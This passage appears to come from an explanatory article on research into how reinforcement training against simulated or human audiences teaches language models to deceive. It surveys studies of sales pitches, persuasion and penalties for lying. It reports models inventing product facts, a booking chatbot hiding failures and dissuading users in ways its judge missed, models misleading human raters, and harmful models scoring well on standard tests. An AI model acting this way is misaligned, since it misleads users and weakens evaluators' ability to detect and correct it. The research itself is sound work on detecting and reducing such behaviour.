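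The paper's abstract makes success and deception look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from a Llama model and the rise from a Qwen model.

The simulated audience was also easy to deceive. Its members saw only the two messages, so they could not check a pitch against the product description. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the description did not mention silicone. A real customer could read the description or return the case. El and Zou acknowledge that people might penalize invented facts in ways their audience could not.

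A repeat of the experiment defined the audience by age, sex, education, income and similar details instead of biographies. Training improved the models' win rates about as much as before, or more. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19.3 per cent, but campaign disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 per cent. Training could therefore raise win rates without increasing every kind of deception, and some of the harmful effects depended on the audience.

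### Are people deceived too?

El and Zou also had people compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This is evidence that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but El and Zou did not check whether people preferred the misleading ones.

False claims probably explain very little of that preference. The model in this comparison was trained with the second method, and GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.60 per cent of its pitches, compared with 2.28 per cent for the untrained model. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won its comparison, those pitches would account for only a small part of the trained model's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in political persuasion. Choosing replies for their effect on people made some models less accurate,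 but the false claims did not seem to make them more persuasive.

There is stronger evidence that people can be misled when they give the reward. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were evaluating answers rather than bargaining, so the study does not measure how often a trained negotiator would deceive a buyer or seller.

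### Penalizing false statements

A designer could reduce the reward whenever the agent says something false. In the earlier example, an invented fact earned an average reward of 0.6 and an honest argument earned 0.5. If a judge catches 20 per cent of inventions and the designer subtracts 1 point for each one caught, inventing a fact averages only 0.4, less than an honest argument. But if the agent finds a type of invention that the judge catches only 5 per cent of the time, that type averages 0.55, which is more than an honest argument earns.

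Some lies are easy to catch in a simulation. If the buyer agent's budget is set at 56 dollars, a program could penalize it for claiming it can't pay more than 30. The designer would first have to decide whether the agent may bluff, since banning bluffs could make it miss some good deals. Checking factual claims in a persuasive argument is harder because the program needs a reliable source to compare them with.

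Williams and colleagues tested something close to a penalty. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to identify harmful conversations, then either removed these from the training data or used them as examples of what not to do. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of these messages, even though its instructions explained that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

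Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did not work well either. In the therapy task, harmful behaviour fell only slightly even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a harmful model could look safe.

Telling a model to be honest is also an unreliable way to prevent deception. El and Zou's models deceived despite explicit instructions to stay truthful. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that telling models to be truthful sometimes made them more deceptive in a nutrition task.

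### Sceptical partners and felt pressure

A partner that resists manipulation could keep manipulation from being rewarded. The simulated persuadee in PERSUARENA, for example, is instructed to end conversations that rely on repeated pressure and to reject vague promises as answers to serious concerns. Training against it therefore gives an agent an incentive to avoid both tactics.

But the persuadee has no way to check facts, so an invented trial result might satisfy it as well as a real one. The judge that scores the persuader's strategy does not assess honesty either. Training against a suspicious partner can even reward concealment. In the hospital scenario, Marcus Webb resists more at any hint of an administrative motive, so the agent may do best by hiding that the hospital's accreditation is at risk.

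Liu, Shen and colleagues, who built PERSUARENA, suggest penalizing pressure directly. They propose adding a fourth question to PROBE-RPO, about whether the persuadee feels pressured, with a "yes" counting against the persuader. The process reward would become

$$r_t = \frac{\sigma_1\,\Delta s_1 + \dots + \sigma_K\,\Delta s_K}{2K}$$

where $K$ is the number of questions, $\Delta s_k$ is the change in the persuadee's answer to question $k$ during turn $t$, and $\sigma_k$ is 1 for the original questions and −1 for the one about pressure.

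Suppose the persuader sends a message setting a blunt deadline, which raises each of the original answers by 0.4 but raises felt pressure by 1.6. The message earns a reward of 0.2 with only the original questions, but adding the fourth question lowers this to −0.05, so the message is no longer encouraged.

Liu, Shen and colleagues describe this question but did not use it in their experiments. Like the other belief rewards, it would count only the change from start to finish. A persuader could frighten someone into changing their mind and then reassure them. If felt pressure returned to its starting level, the total penalty would be zero. The designer could avoid this by penalizing the highest level of pressure during the conversation instead of the change.

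The question would also miss deception that the persuadee does not notice. A buyer who believes a false claim about a product may feel no pressure, so an agent penalized only for pressure could still learn to lie.
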